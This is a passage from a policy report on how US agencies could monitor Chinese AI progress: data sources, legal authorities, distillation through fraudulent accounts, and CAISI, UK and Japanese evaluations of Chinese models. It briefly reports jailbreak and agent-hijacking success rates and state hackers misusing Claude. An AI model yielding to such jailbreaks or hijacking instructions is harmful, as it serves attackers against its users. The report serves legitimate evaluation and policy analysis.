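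In June, NIST arranged for SRI International, a nonprofit research institute, to establish a center for manufacturing quantum technologies. That agreement may be a better model for a small trial. Commerce could try a similar one for testing foreign chips, and learn whether an outside team was useful to BIS before committing to an FFRDC. The team might not get an FFRDC's special access to sensitive data, so it could start with chips bought on the open market and models that anyone can download.

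## What data the team could collect, and under what authority

A small team could start with chips bought on the open market and models anyone can download. It would need nobody's permission, but it would see only what foreign firms choose to sell or release. To learn more, it would have to persuade American companies to share what they know, compel them to hand over records, or get classified information from the intelligence agencies. The best place in government for the team depends partly on which of these it needs.

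| Source | What it shows | When it arrives | Who can see it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | What a released model can do | Day of release | Anyone | The developer may have a better model |
| Technical papers | Model design, sometimes chips and training time | Usually with the release | Anyone | Authors choose what to report |
| Company filings | Spending, losses, shareholders | Months later | Anyone | Subsidised computing may not appear |
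| Procurement notices | What Chinese agencies want to buy | Around the time of purchase | Anyone with access to the site | Secret purchases are missing |
| Chip teardowns | How a chip was made, and often by whom | After the chip goes on sale | Whoever pays the laboratory | One chip can't reveal how many exist |
| Developers' misuse reports | Attempts to copy or abuse American models | Days to months later | The developer and anyone it tells | The developer may blame the wrong party |
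| Licence and shipment records | Legal exports | Before shipment | BIS and some other agencies | Smuggled goods are missing |
| Cloud-customer records | Who rents computing power | Almost at once | The cloud company | The customer may be a front |
| Compulsory surveys | Whatever BIS asks about | Often about a year later | BIS | Companies may not know the answer |
| Satellite images | Buildings, power supply, cooling | Within days | Anyone, if the images are commercial | The building may be empty |
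| Informants and intercepted messages | Plans and unreleased work | Sometimes months ahead | Cleared officials | People boast, guess and lie |

### Public sources

Downloadable weights are the most useful public source because a tester can measure the model directly. But the weights don't show which chips the developer used, how long the training took or where the data came from. Outsiders mostly depend on what the developer writes for those details.

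In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about $5.6 million at rental prices. Many people took this for the whole cost of developing the model, although DeepSeek stated in its paper that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. A team of engineers could have avoided that mistake by reading the paper, but they would have had more trouble checking whether DeepSeek really used 2,048 chips.

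Company accounts offer a partial check. Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and must now publish audited figures. But the House Homeland Security Committee reports that leading Chinese developers receive subsidised computing power and support from state investment funds. A developer's accounts could therefore show modest spending on computing even if it used many chips.

Chinese government and military bodies also publish records of many of their purchases. Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found 343 AI contracts among roughly 66,000 Chinese military purchase records from 2020. These records are good evidence of what the military wants AI for, but weaker evidence of how well the products work. China could also easily restrict access to them. In 2023, some Chinese commercial databases cut off foreign subscribers.

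Chip teardowns are slow, but the evidence they produce is hard to fake. In 2023 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a new Huawei phone that was already on sale. It found a processor that the Chinese company SMIC had made with a 7-nanometre process, much more advanced than American controls were meant to allow. A year later, TechInsights found silicon made by Taiwan's TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor, a strong sign that someone had got around the controls.

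The team could print any of this evidence in a public rule, and a company that disagreed could check it.

### What American developers can see

American AI companies know things about their Chinese rivals that no public source contains, because the rivals use their models.

To distil a stronger model, a developer writes many prompts that call for a particular skill, such as fixing a program in several steps. It sends them to that model and trains its own to give similar answers. Anthropic and OpenAI don't sell to customers in China, so a Chinese developer has to use false identities or buy access from resellers, who may run thousands of accounts at once.

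In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same behaviour. In Moonshot's case, some details matched the public profiles of senior staff.

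The content of the prompts may be more valuable to an early-warning team than their number. Anthropic said it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. An American developer that reads such prompts can learn which skills a Chinese competitor is trying to build before the competitor announces anything.

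Ordinary misuse reports are also useful. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organizations, in a campaign it had detected two months earlier. If Chinese state hackers disguised themselves to use an American model, they probably thought it was better for the job than the Chinese models available to them. That is modest evidence about the capability gap.

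When attackers download a model and run it themselves, its developer can't see how they use it. The House committee describes breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. If the attacker ran the model on private machines, no AI company would have had a log of the prompts.

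### How much the distillation evidence proves

The US government now largely agrees with the developers. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the NSA, CISA and the FBI assessed in their September advisory that the campaigns of the six Chinese developers they named were industrial in scale and that the Chinese government was probably aware of them.

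DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on the R1 model. Its researchers told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They accepted that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which contain text that other AI systems wrote. This explanation weakens one popular kind of evidence, because a Chinese model may call itself ChatGPT simply from having learned from the many ChatGPT answers on the web.

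It is a poor answer to Anthropic's evidence, since sending 13 million prompts through false accounts must have been deliberate. But Anthropic competes with these firms and has asked for tighter controls on China, and outsiders can't inspect its logs. Some of the traffic may also have come from Chinese engineers using Claude to write ordinary code, which breaks Anthropic's rules but isn't distillation.

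Even if every attribution is right, the logs show only that the firms tried to copy American models, not how much the copying helped. The House committee went further and concluded that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities taken from American models. To establish that, someone would have to estimate how good the Chinese models would have been without the copied answers. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are a tiny amount of text compared with what a large model is trained on, though a small set of well-chosen examples can still teach a model a useful skill.

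This uncertainty matters less for judging what a Chinese model can do today, because a copied skill works as well as an original one. It matters a good deal for forecasts, because a developer that depends on copying may slow down when American firms block its accounts, while one that does its own research may not.

Some American firms also help Chinese developers legally. Bot Mutiny notes that the House report cites a *Forbes* estimate that American data-labelling firms sell Chinese laboratories about $500 million of training data a year. The committees do not confirm the figure. If the estimate is roughly right, those firms' order books would show which skills Chinese developers are paying to improve, and reading them would not require breaking into anything.

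### The House investigation

The November 2026 House report is a good test of how much investigators can learn by asking. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party began the investigation in April. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees wanted to know where Chinese open-weight models come from, how developers train them, whether unauthorized distillation is involved, and how companies obtain the models.

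The committees sent document requests to three American companies and received briefings, written answers and internal evaluation records. They also consulted AI developers and security executives, held closed meetings with agencies and academics, and received classified briefings. Because they relied on the September advisory and talked to the same American developers, their conclusions on distillation are not fully independent of the earlier accusations.

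The company records are new evidence. Bot Mutiny gives these details from the report:

- Airbnb uses customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, on American servers, for an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day.
- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a Moonshot AI model. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified it.
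- DoorDash had authorized 25 Chinese model families for uses that cost at least $5,000 each to run. The company told the committees that it could switch most of these uses to another model very quickly, but might need as long as six months where a Chinese model was built into a bigger system.

The committees do not seem to accuse any of the three of breaking the law. They call the cases illustrative, and three companies are too few to show how common the practice is. As a broader measure, they report that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads over the previous year on the leading site for open models. Download counts are a rough guide to use at best, because an automated system may fetch the same file hundreds of times, while a company can download a model once and serve millions of customers with it.

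The report concludes that nobody can easily track this use, because an American company can run a Chinese model without paying or even contacting its developer. Users can also alter a model, rename it and put it inside another product. NIST would have trouble finding such uses through voluntary reports, since some companies that use these products won't know they contain a Chinese model.

American companies' use of Chinese models matters for export controls mainly as evidence of foreign availability. If Airbnb can replace an American model with a Chinese one, a company in Brazil or Indonesia probably can too, and refusing it the American model would achieve little. This argument works for customer service, but it doesn't show that a Chinese model could replace the most capable American models at finding security flaws.

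The committees made 12 recommendations, including a standard for recording where a model came from, an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product, and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, also lists a proposed ban on using Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. One group of recommendations concerns sharing information about threats, and another concerns penalties for illicit copying.

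The bill of materials would help the team find Chinese models inside the United States, but it would not show what Chinese developers are keeping private. Threat sharing would be more useful for that, because one developer could warn others about a network of false accounts and help them recognise it. The prompts sent from those accounts would also be worth passing to the government.

### Records the government can demand

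Besides applying for licences, American exporters file an electronic record of most significant shipments before the goods leave. The record lists the buyer, value and control classification. Exporters also have to keep their own export records for five years, and BIS can inspect or subpoena those records.

These records are strong evidence of lawful trade, but a licence only permits a shipment, so an analyst who counts licences may count chips that were never shipped. The records also contain little evidence of diversion, because no American exporter files a record when a server moves from Malaysia to China. In November 2026, the Select Committee alleged in a separate report that China uses sophisticated smuggling networks and industrial-scale fraud to get advanced chips, according to *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial-scale fraud* (2026). The more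 smuggling there is, the more an estimate based on shipment records will understate China's supply.

Cloud companies could fill part of the gap. They know who is paying, how many chips the customer is using and for how long. A customer that uses thousands of chips together for weeks may well be training a large model. Commerce proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report certain large training runs, but it does not appear to have issued a final rule. The remote-access rule of November 2026 instead relies on licences for the chips. Neither approach helps BIS much with a Chinese cloud company that runs Chinese chips.

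The broadest power to ask questions comes from Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilizing industry. The section lets the president demand information from companies about the industrial base, and the president has delegated part of this power to Commerce. Refusing to answer is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. BIS uses this power to survey whole industries.

In 2024, BIS surveyed American companies about which of their products contained older kinds of chips from Chinese factories. It found that such chips were very common, but about half of the companies couldn't say whether they had any. BIS published the findings a year after announcing the survey in December 2023. That is soon enough for a study of supply chains, but too slow for tracking AI models, because a Chinese developer may release several in a year.

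### The attempt to make developers report

President Biden tried to use the same law to monitor frontier AI. His executive order of October 2023 told Commerce to require reports from companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which was more than any known model had used at the time. The companies would report their training plans, the security of their model weights and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have to report those clusters.

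In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have required the reports every quarter. Critics argued that Congress had passed the Defense Production Act to secure supplies in an emergency, not to regulate software research. The courts never had to decide the question, because President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before BIS finalized the rule.

The reports would have covered American developers, so BIS would have learned very little directly about China from them. It would still have learned about American capabilities, which is one side of the capability gap, without relying on companies to volunteer the information. CAISI now gets some of that information through its voluntary testing agreements.

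Trump's revocation left Section 705 in place, so a later president could try again to require reporting without a new law. But the section expires unless Congress keeps renewing it, and companies would have good reason to challenge a permanent reporting system based on it. Congress could solve both problems by creating a specific duty to report.

### What secret sources add

Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, already lets intelligence agencies collect foreign intelligence abroad, so they don't need a new law to study Chinese AI companies. But they may lack someone who knows which facts to ask for.

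An informant might report that a Chinese laboratory has trained a model "as good as" the best American one. An engineer would want to know which test was used, how many attempts the model had, and whether the laboratory's managers were trying to impress an investor. The agency may get answers if it can go back to the informant. An intercepted message has the advantage that it probably wasn't written for American readers, but its author may still be mistaken, and one message rarely includes the details of a test.

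Satellite images are easier to share because private companies sell them. They can show a new data centre, its electrical substation and its cooling equipment. Analysts can use these to roughly estimate the maximum number of chips the data centre could run, but they can't tell from the images whether the owner has bought the chips.

Secret sources are most valuable when the public ones disagree or run out. If a Chinese developer's paper describes 2,000 chips and satellite images show room for 50,000, the agencies have good reason to look for a message from the developer's supplier. Without such a lead, they would have to search a large industry for the few laboratories that matter.

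### Combining company records with secrets

Suppose an American cloud company notices that a customer in Singapore has rented 8,000 chips, and the NSA knows from an intercepted message that the customer is a front for a Chinese developer. The team would need both facts, but the law makes it hard to combine them.

The cloud company may not be allowed to volunteer its half of the data. The Stored Communications Act generally bars companies that offer communication or remote computing services to the public from giving customer records to the government without legal process. One exception allows a provider to disclose records when necessary to protect its rights or property. A developer that reports people copying its model can probably use this exception, but a cloud company has a much weaker claim to it when the customer pays on time and breaks no rules. BIS can issue a subpoena, but it first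 has to know which company to send it to.

Congress also passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to protect companies that share signs of cyberattacks. Its definition of a threat excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. Distillation through false identities may involve enough other misconduct to count as a threat, but a cautious company lawyer would want Congress to say so. Any bill that follows the House report's advice on sharing information could usefully settle this.

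Once the government has the records, other rules limit who can read them. The Trade Secrets Act also restricts disclosure unless another law authorizes it. The Defense Production Act protects confidential survey answers from publication unless the president finds that secrecy would harm national defence, and the export-control statute protects licence applications in a similar way. These laws mainly restrict publication, and agencies can often share the records with each other. However, a company that supplied records for one purpose may object when another office uses them to restrict its sales.

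The intelligence agencies also can't collect and keep information about an American company as freely as they can about a company in Beijing, because the American company usually counts as a "US person". They have to follow procedures approved by the attorney general, and a customer list full of other American companies would need particular care.

It is fairly easy to copy the cloud company's records onto a classified system, where a cleared analyst can compare them with the intercepted message. Moving the finding off that system is harder, because it depends on the message and is therefore likely to be classified. BIS could order the company to stop serving the customer, but might not be able to explain why.

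Agencies sometimes deal with this by writing a second version without the details that identify the source. Here it might read, "The government believes that this customer acts for a Chinese AI developer." That would be enough for the cloud company to check its own files. Whichever agency housed the team, it would need someone authorized to approve such versions quickly.

### China's draft controls on AI exports

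Downloadable models are the most convenient source, but access to them depends on Chinese policy. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and its science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to their catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026, known in English as Announcement No. 48).

China's catalogue of export-controlled technologies has two parts, according to CSET's translation of an earlier version, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025). Companies can't export anything in the first part and need permission to export anything in the second. Other laws govern how officials decide whether to grant permission.

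An annex to the announcement contains the technical limits. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in a Chinese news magazine, reports that a large model would need permission if it met any one of these conditions:

- the computation reaches 10^26 operations, the same number as in Biden's reporting order;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

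Models trained on what Chinese law calls "important data" would also be restricted, and exporting models trained on the more sensitive "core data" would be prohibited. The ranking condition is odd for a legal rule, since a model could drop out of the top ten, and perhaps out of the controls, because a U.S. company had released a better one.

According to the magazine, Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 each have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten.

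For now, the draft does little to stop downloads. It excludes technology that is already public, so it doesn't cover the open versions of Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max or DeepSeek V4 Pro. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so the exclusion doesn't apply to it. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that future open releases could get automatic licences. The ministry's spokesperson described these licences as close to immediate approval on filing, and said the government wanted to encourage open source.

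The ministry published the catalogue changes as a draft, with public comments due by 15 November. But a temporary registration duty took effect on 16 October and lasts until the final version takes effect. Before transferring a listed technology abroad or licensing it for use there, a Chinese company must register the recipient, the country, the purpose and the expected price. The duty also applies when a foreign party takes control of the technology's owner. A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The same day, EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that the weights of Z.ai's latest model were public.

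Chinese developers can still give their models away, but the government could stop them simply by keeping the same thresholds and ending the automatic licences. The House committee says that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. It also quotes a Chinese government instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", which would be hard without releasing good models. China may try to do both by releasing most models and holding back a few, perhaps those that are best at hacking. The draft already proposes to prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and to restrict exports of technology for finding security flaws.

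AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that the proposals cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but exclude access through programming interfaces. Under these rules, CAISI could still pay to use a Chinese model online, but it could no longer remove the model's refusals or safely ask it secret questions.

Because the draft exempts what is already public, the team should save a copy of every important Chinese model on the day it appears. Saving copies would cost little, and testers could then run new tests on old models even if later models stayed in China.

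### How to tell whether voluntary access is enough

A review of past cases could show how much the team needs classified intelligence. An auditor with the right clearances, such as GAO, could list the 20 most important Chinese models and chips of the past three years. For each, the auditor would record what public sources and willing companies had revealed a month before release, then compare that with the intelligence agencies' files from the same date. If the secret files had seldom changed the estimate, NIST could do most of the work on models with what it has. If they had often given several months' warning, the team would need regular access to them.

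The auditor should count false alarms too. An agency that predicted ten breakthroughs and got three right may have been less useful than a public forecast that was usually a few weeks late.

CAISI could check its dealings with companies in a similar way by recording each request for information about foreign models, how long the company took to answer and whether it refused. A pattern of slow or partial answers on distillation would support a legal duty to report. If companies answer promptly and hold back only their customers' names, a narrower change to the privacy rules might be enough.

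The next large Chinese models will provide further evidence on whether the team needs compulsory and secret sources. If Moonshot AI's successor to Kimi K3 passes the 2-trillion-parameter threshold and can still be downloaded for free, testers will have lost very little access. If Moonshot offers it only online, or only inside China, the argument for those sources will be much stronger.

Voluntary information about chips already looks insufficient. Honest exporters can describe their own sales, but smugglers won't report theirs, and Chinese chipmakers have no reason to tell the US government how many working chips they make.

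## Testing foreign models: methods, results and disputes

Chinese AI developers have no more reason than Chinese chipmakers to share information with the US government, but testers who have a copy of a model don't need its developer's help. CAISI runs downloaded Chinese models on its own servers, gives them the same tasks as American models, and uses the scores to estimate the capability gap. In May 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months. Officials need to know why these figures differ when they decide whether an export control still delays Chinese AI development.

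### From test scores to months

The method that CAISI (2026) uses comes from exam marking, where it goes by the name of item response theory. The AI models are the students and the tasks are the questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI can't observe ability or difficulty directly, so it estimates both by finding the values that best fit a table of which models solved which tasks. Because the method estimates difficulty, it can compare models tested on different benchmarks, provided the benchmarks overlap enough. The May chart drew on 35 models and 16 benchmarks, only nine of which appear in the main table of results.

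Five domains have equal weight: hacking (which CAISI calls cyber), software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Benchmarks within a domain also count equally. Without this weighting, a set of 285 hacking puzzles would far outweigh a mathematics test with 30 problems.

The formula is easiest to understand in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI reports ability on a scale like the one for chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times DeepSeek's (10^(460/400)). On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, its odds are 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed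 about 93 per cent of the time. On a task that DeepSeek solves one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61 per cent of the time.

To convert a gap in points into months, CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date. It then fits a least-squares line through each country's frontier models, meaning those that beat every earlier model from the same country. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the lines begin with OpenAI's o1, when frontier models started to reason before answering. A shaded band shows the 95 per cent confidence interval for each line. In May the American line ran roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one. This matched the result for DeepSeek V4, which performed about as well as GPT-5, a model OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

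CAISI gave no margin of error for the eight-month gap, but its scores allow a rough estimate. Each of the two ability scores has a 95 per cent margin of 28 points. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the American frontier rose by 460 points in eight months, or nearly 60 a month, so an error of 28 points would change the gap by only about two weeks. The choice of tests can change it much more. DeepSeek V4 scored 96 or 97 per cent on all three mathematics tests, and every American model in the table scored at least 90, so those tests hardly separate them. On the hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 71 per cent, while CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a sample at 32 per cent. A single figure in months averages over these differences and may be wrong for both mathematics and hacking.

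### What CAISI has found

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other federal agencies. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best, V3.1.

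The differences in security were larger. DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as American frontier models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert it from the user's task. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's refusals, the DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the report showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", a stronger conclusion than the capability scores support.

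Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking that November. CAISI found it the most capable Chinese model so far but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, both Chinese models scored 40 per cent and GPT-5 scored 73.5. In mathematics, Kimi scored higher than GPT-5 on one test, 93.1 per cent to 91.8, but lower on the other, 84.3 to 91.9.

CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro followed in May 2026, and its report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model when it came out. It performed about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and about as well in hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. CAISI didn't state the lag in months, but judging by release dates, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind GPT-5.2 overall and about four months behind Opus 4.6 in hacking.

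For GLM-5.2, CAISI added a hacking test called ExploitBench, which has since become the main benchmark for Chinese models. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it from 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to write the most powerful attack it can. It can earn up to 16 marks per flaw, for results ranging from reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. GLM-5.2 earned 21 per cent of the marks, compared with 38 per cent for Opus 4.8, 41 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 57 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, then the strongest.

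Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better, scoring 32 per cent on ExploitBench in the joint test by CAISI and its British partner. But it never managed to run its own code on any of the 41 flaws, while the best American models did so on about 20. In an attack on a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the most reliable American models finished it in six or seven.

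CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability on 17 September 2026 and judged it the most capable open-weight model in that field. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) went further in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, writing that the model could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could in April. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index from the research group Epoch AI and placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier, around February. Barry's and Anthropic's accounts are compatible, since a model can have the same kind of skill as Mythos Preview but be much less good at it.

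| Model | Released | CAISI's results published | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | January to August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | No figure in months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | No figure in months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | About 8 months overall |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | About 6 months overall and 4 in hacking, from the dates of the matching American models |
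| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | No figure in months; hacking tests only |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 6 to 7 months in hacking, by Barry's estimate |

In early December, GLM-5.3 was still the latest Chinese model on NIST's list of CAISI's work. The listed evaluations cover models from three developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, and none is devoted to a model from Alibaba or Baidu.

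### Private tests and DeepSeek's own scores

In its technical report, DeepSeek presented V4 as about equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then roughly two months old. CAISI and DeepSeek disagree about which tests to count, not about the scores. CAISI reproduced one of the scores, on a science test called GPQA-Diamond, to check that it had set up the model correctly.

| Test | Who can see the questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
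|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Anyone | 90% | 91% |
| FrontierScience (science) | Anyone | 74% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Anyone | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Anyone | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | CAISI | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | ARC Prize Foundation and a few others | 46% | 63% |

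DeepSeek nearly matched Opus 4.6 on the first three tests in the table and fell well behind on the last three, none of which appeared in its own report. PortBench and the ARC puzzles are held-out benchmarks, whose questions are kept private so that developers can't train on them. DeepSeek's training data may have contained public questions or close copies, or V4 may be worse at the skills the private tests require. The scores don't show which explanation is right, but CAISI could find out by writing fresh questions in the style of a public test and checking whether DeepSeek's score fell by more than the American models' scores.

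Private questions make a test harder to cheat on, but also harder for outsiders to check. A Chinese developer could fairly point out that an American agency wrote PortBench, graded it, and announced that American models had won. CAISI's main answer is that it committed to the whole suite in advance and didn't choose benchmarks by their results. This rules out the worst kind of bias, in which a tester tries 30 tests and reports the nine that suit it. It doesn't show that the suite was balanced, and outsiders have only CAISI's word for the commitment. CAISI could easily make this commitment more credible by publishing the list of tests before the next big Chinese release, along with a digital fingerprint of the private questions that would reveal any later change. In May, it promised to publish a full description of PortBench.

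The hacking puzzles make the eight-month figure more credible, because outsiders can run them and DeepSeek trailed on them too. CAISI has also published results favorable to Chinese models. It found that DeepSeek V4 was cheap for its ability, and in July it reported that none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

The test suite has changed since May, however. The GLM-5.2 report adds ExploitBench and has no abstract-reasoning test. DeepSeek V4 was weak on the ARC abstract-reasoning puzzles, so leaving them out could narrow the measured gap for any Chinese model with the same weakness. The drop in the measured gap from eight months in May to six in July therefore does not prove that China gained two months.

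### Smaller gaps from other testers

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that, for hacking alone, the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. One test was a set of 70 short tasks, each needing a particular hacking skill, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Opus 4.6, a model four months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The other test was an attack on a simulated network, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a model that was seven months older and hadn't been at the frontier even when it was released.

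Part of the apparent dispute between the four-month and eight-month estimates comes from comparing different models and abilities. CAISI and UK AISI both matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6 in hacking, so both put it four months behind. CAISI's eight-month figure is for DeepSeek's general ability across five domains.

Tests of longer tasks tend to show a bigger gap. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, ranked GLM-5.2 near GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 overall. But GLM-5.2 solved none of the challenges in a suite of long attack scenarios, and both American models did better. UK AISI treats its own network result as weaker evidence than its short-task results because it comes from fewer tests. AISI also can't tell whether a model stops because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. Still, AISI and Irregular found the same weakness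 in GLM-5.2 using different tests.

GLM-5.3 seems to have reduced that weakness. It completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Completing an attack at least once is weak evidence of reliability, but an attacker who can retry may need only one success.

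Some measures show almost no gap between Chinese and American models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models in some tests. In August, FrontierSWE, a benchmark of difficult software projects, ranked GLM-5.3 second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. The ranking is good evidence of the model's programming ability but weak evidence of its other abilities, since Z.ai built the model for coding.

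### How settings can hide an ability

Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench in the autumn and at first got an implausible result. The new model averaged 0.61 points out of 16, while its predecessor, GLM-5.2, averaged 2.80. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report, the testers then read the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had never submitted an attack for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks.

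The fault was in the software that passes messages between the model and its tools. The testers changed three settings affecting whether the model reasons and whether it has access to its earlier reasoning. When they reran both Chinese models, GLM-5.3 rose to 8.34 marks, nearly 14 times its first score. GLM-5.2 rose only slightly, to 3.37. Opus 4.8's score was 5.22. The institute couldn't say which change had mattered most.

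Testers also differ in how many attempts they count:

| Who ran ExploitBench | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | How GLM-5.3 was scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's institute, first settings | 17.5% | 3.8% | One attempt per task |
| Japan's institute, corrected settings | 21% | 52% | One attempt per task |
| Z.ai | – | About 54% | Successes combined over three versions of the test |
| CAISI | 21% | About 61% | Best of three attempts |

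Z.ai describes its method on the model's page, *GLM-5.3*. Counting the best of three attempts can only raise a score, so CAISI's 61 per cent and the Japanese 52 per cent may reflect the same ability. CAISI's figure is also comparable with the 57 per cent that Mythos Preview scored in July only if both models had the same number of attempts.

If the Japanese testers had stopped after the first run, they would have told their government that a dangerous model was nearly harmless. CAISI has some protection against this mistake because it uses the developer's recommended settings, including the one that preserves a model's reasoning. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it also used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. CAISI checks its set-up by reproducing a few of the developer's published scores, but those it has reproduced come from question-and-answer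 tests, which might not reveal a fault that appears only when a model uses tools for hours. The Japanese testers found their fault because the result contradicted other reports about GLM-5.3, and they would have had less reason to look for one if the model had been unknown.

A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one. A model that produces a working attack has shown it can do so, at least with the help it had in the test, but a failure may only mean that the testers used the model badly. UK AISI accepts that its figures probably understate the capabilities of open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

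### Cost comparisons and missing censorship tests

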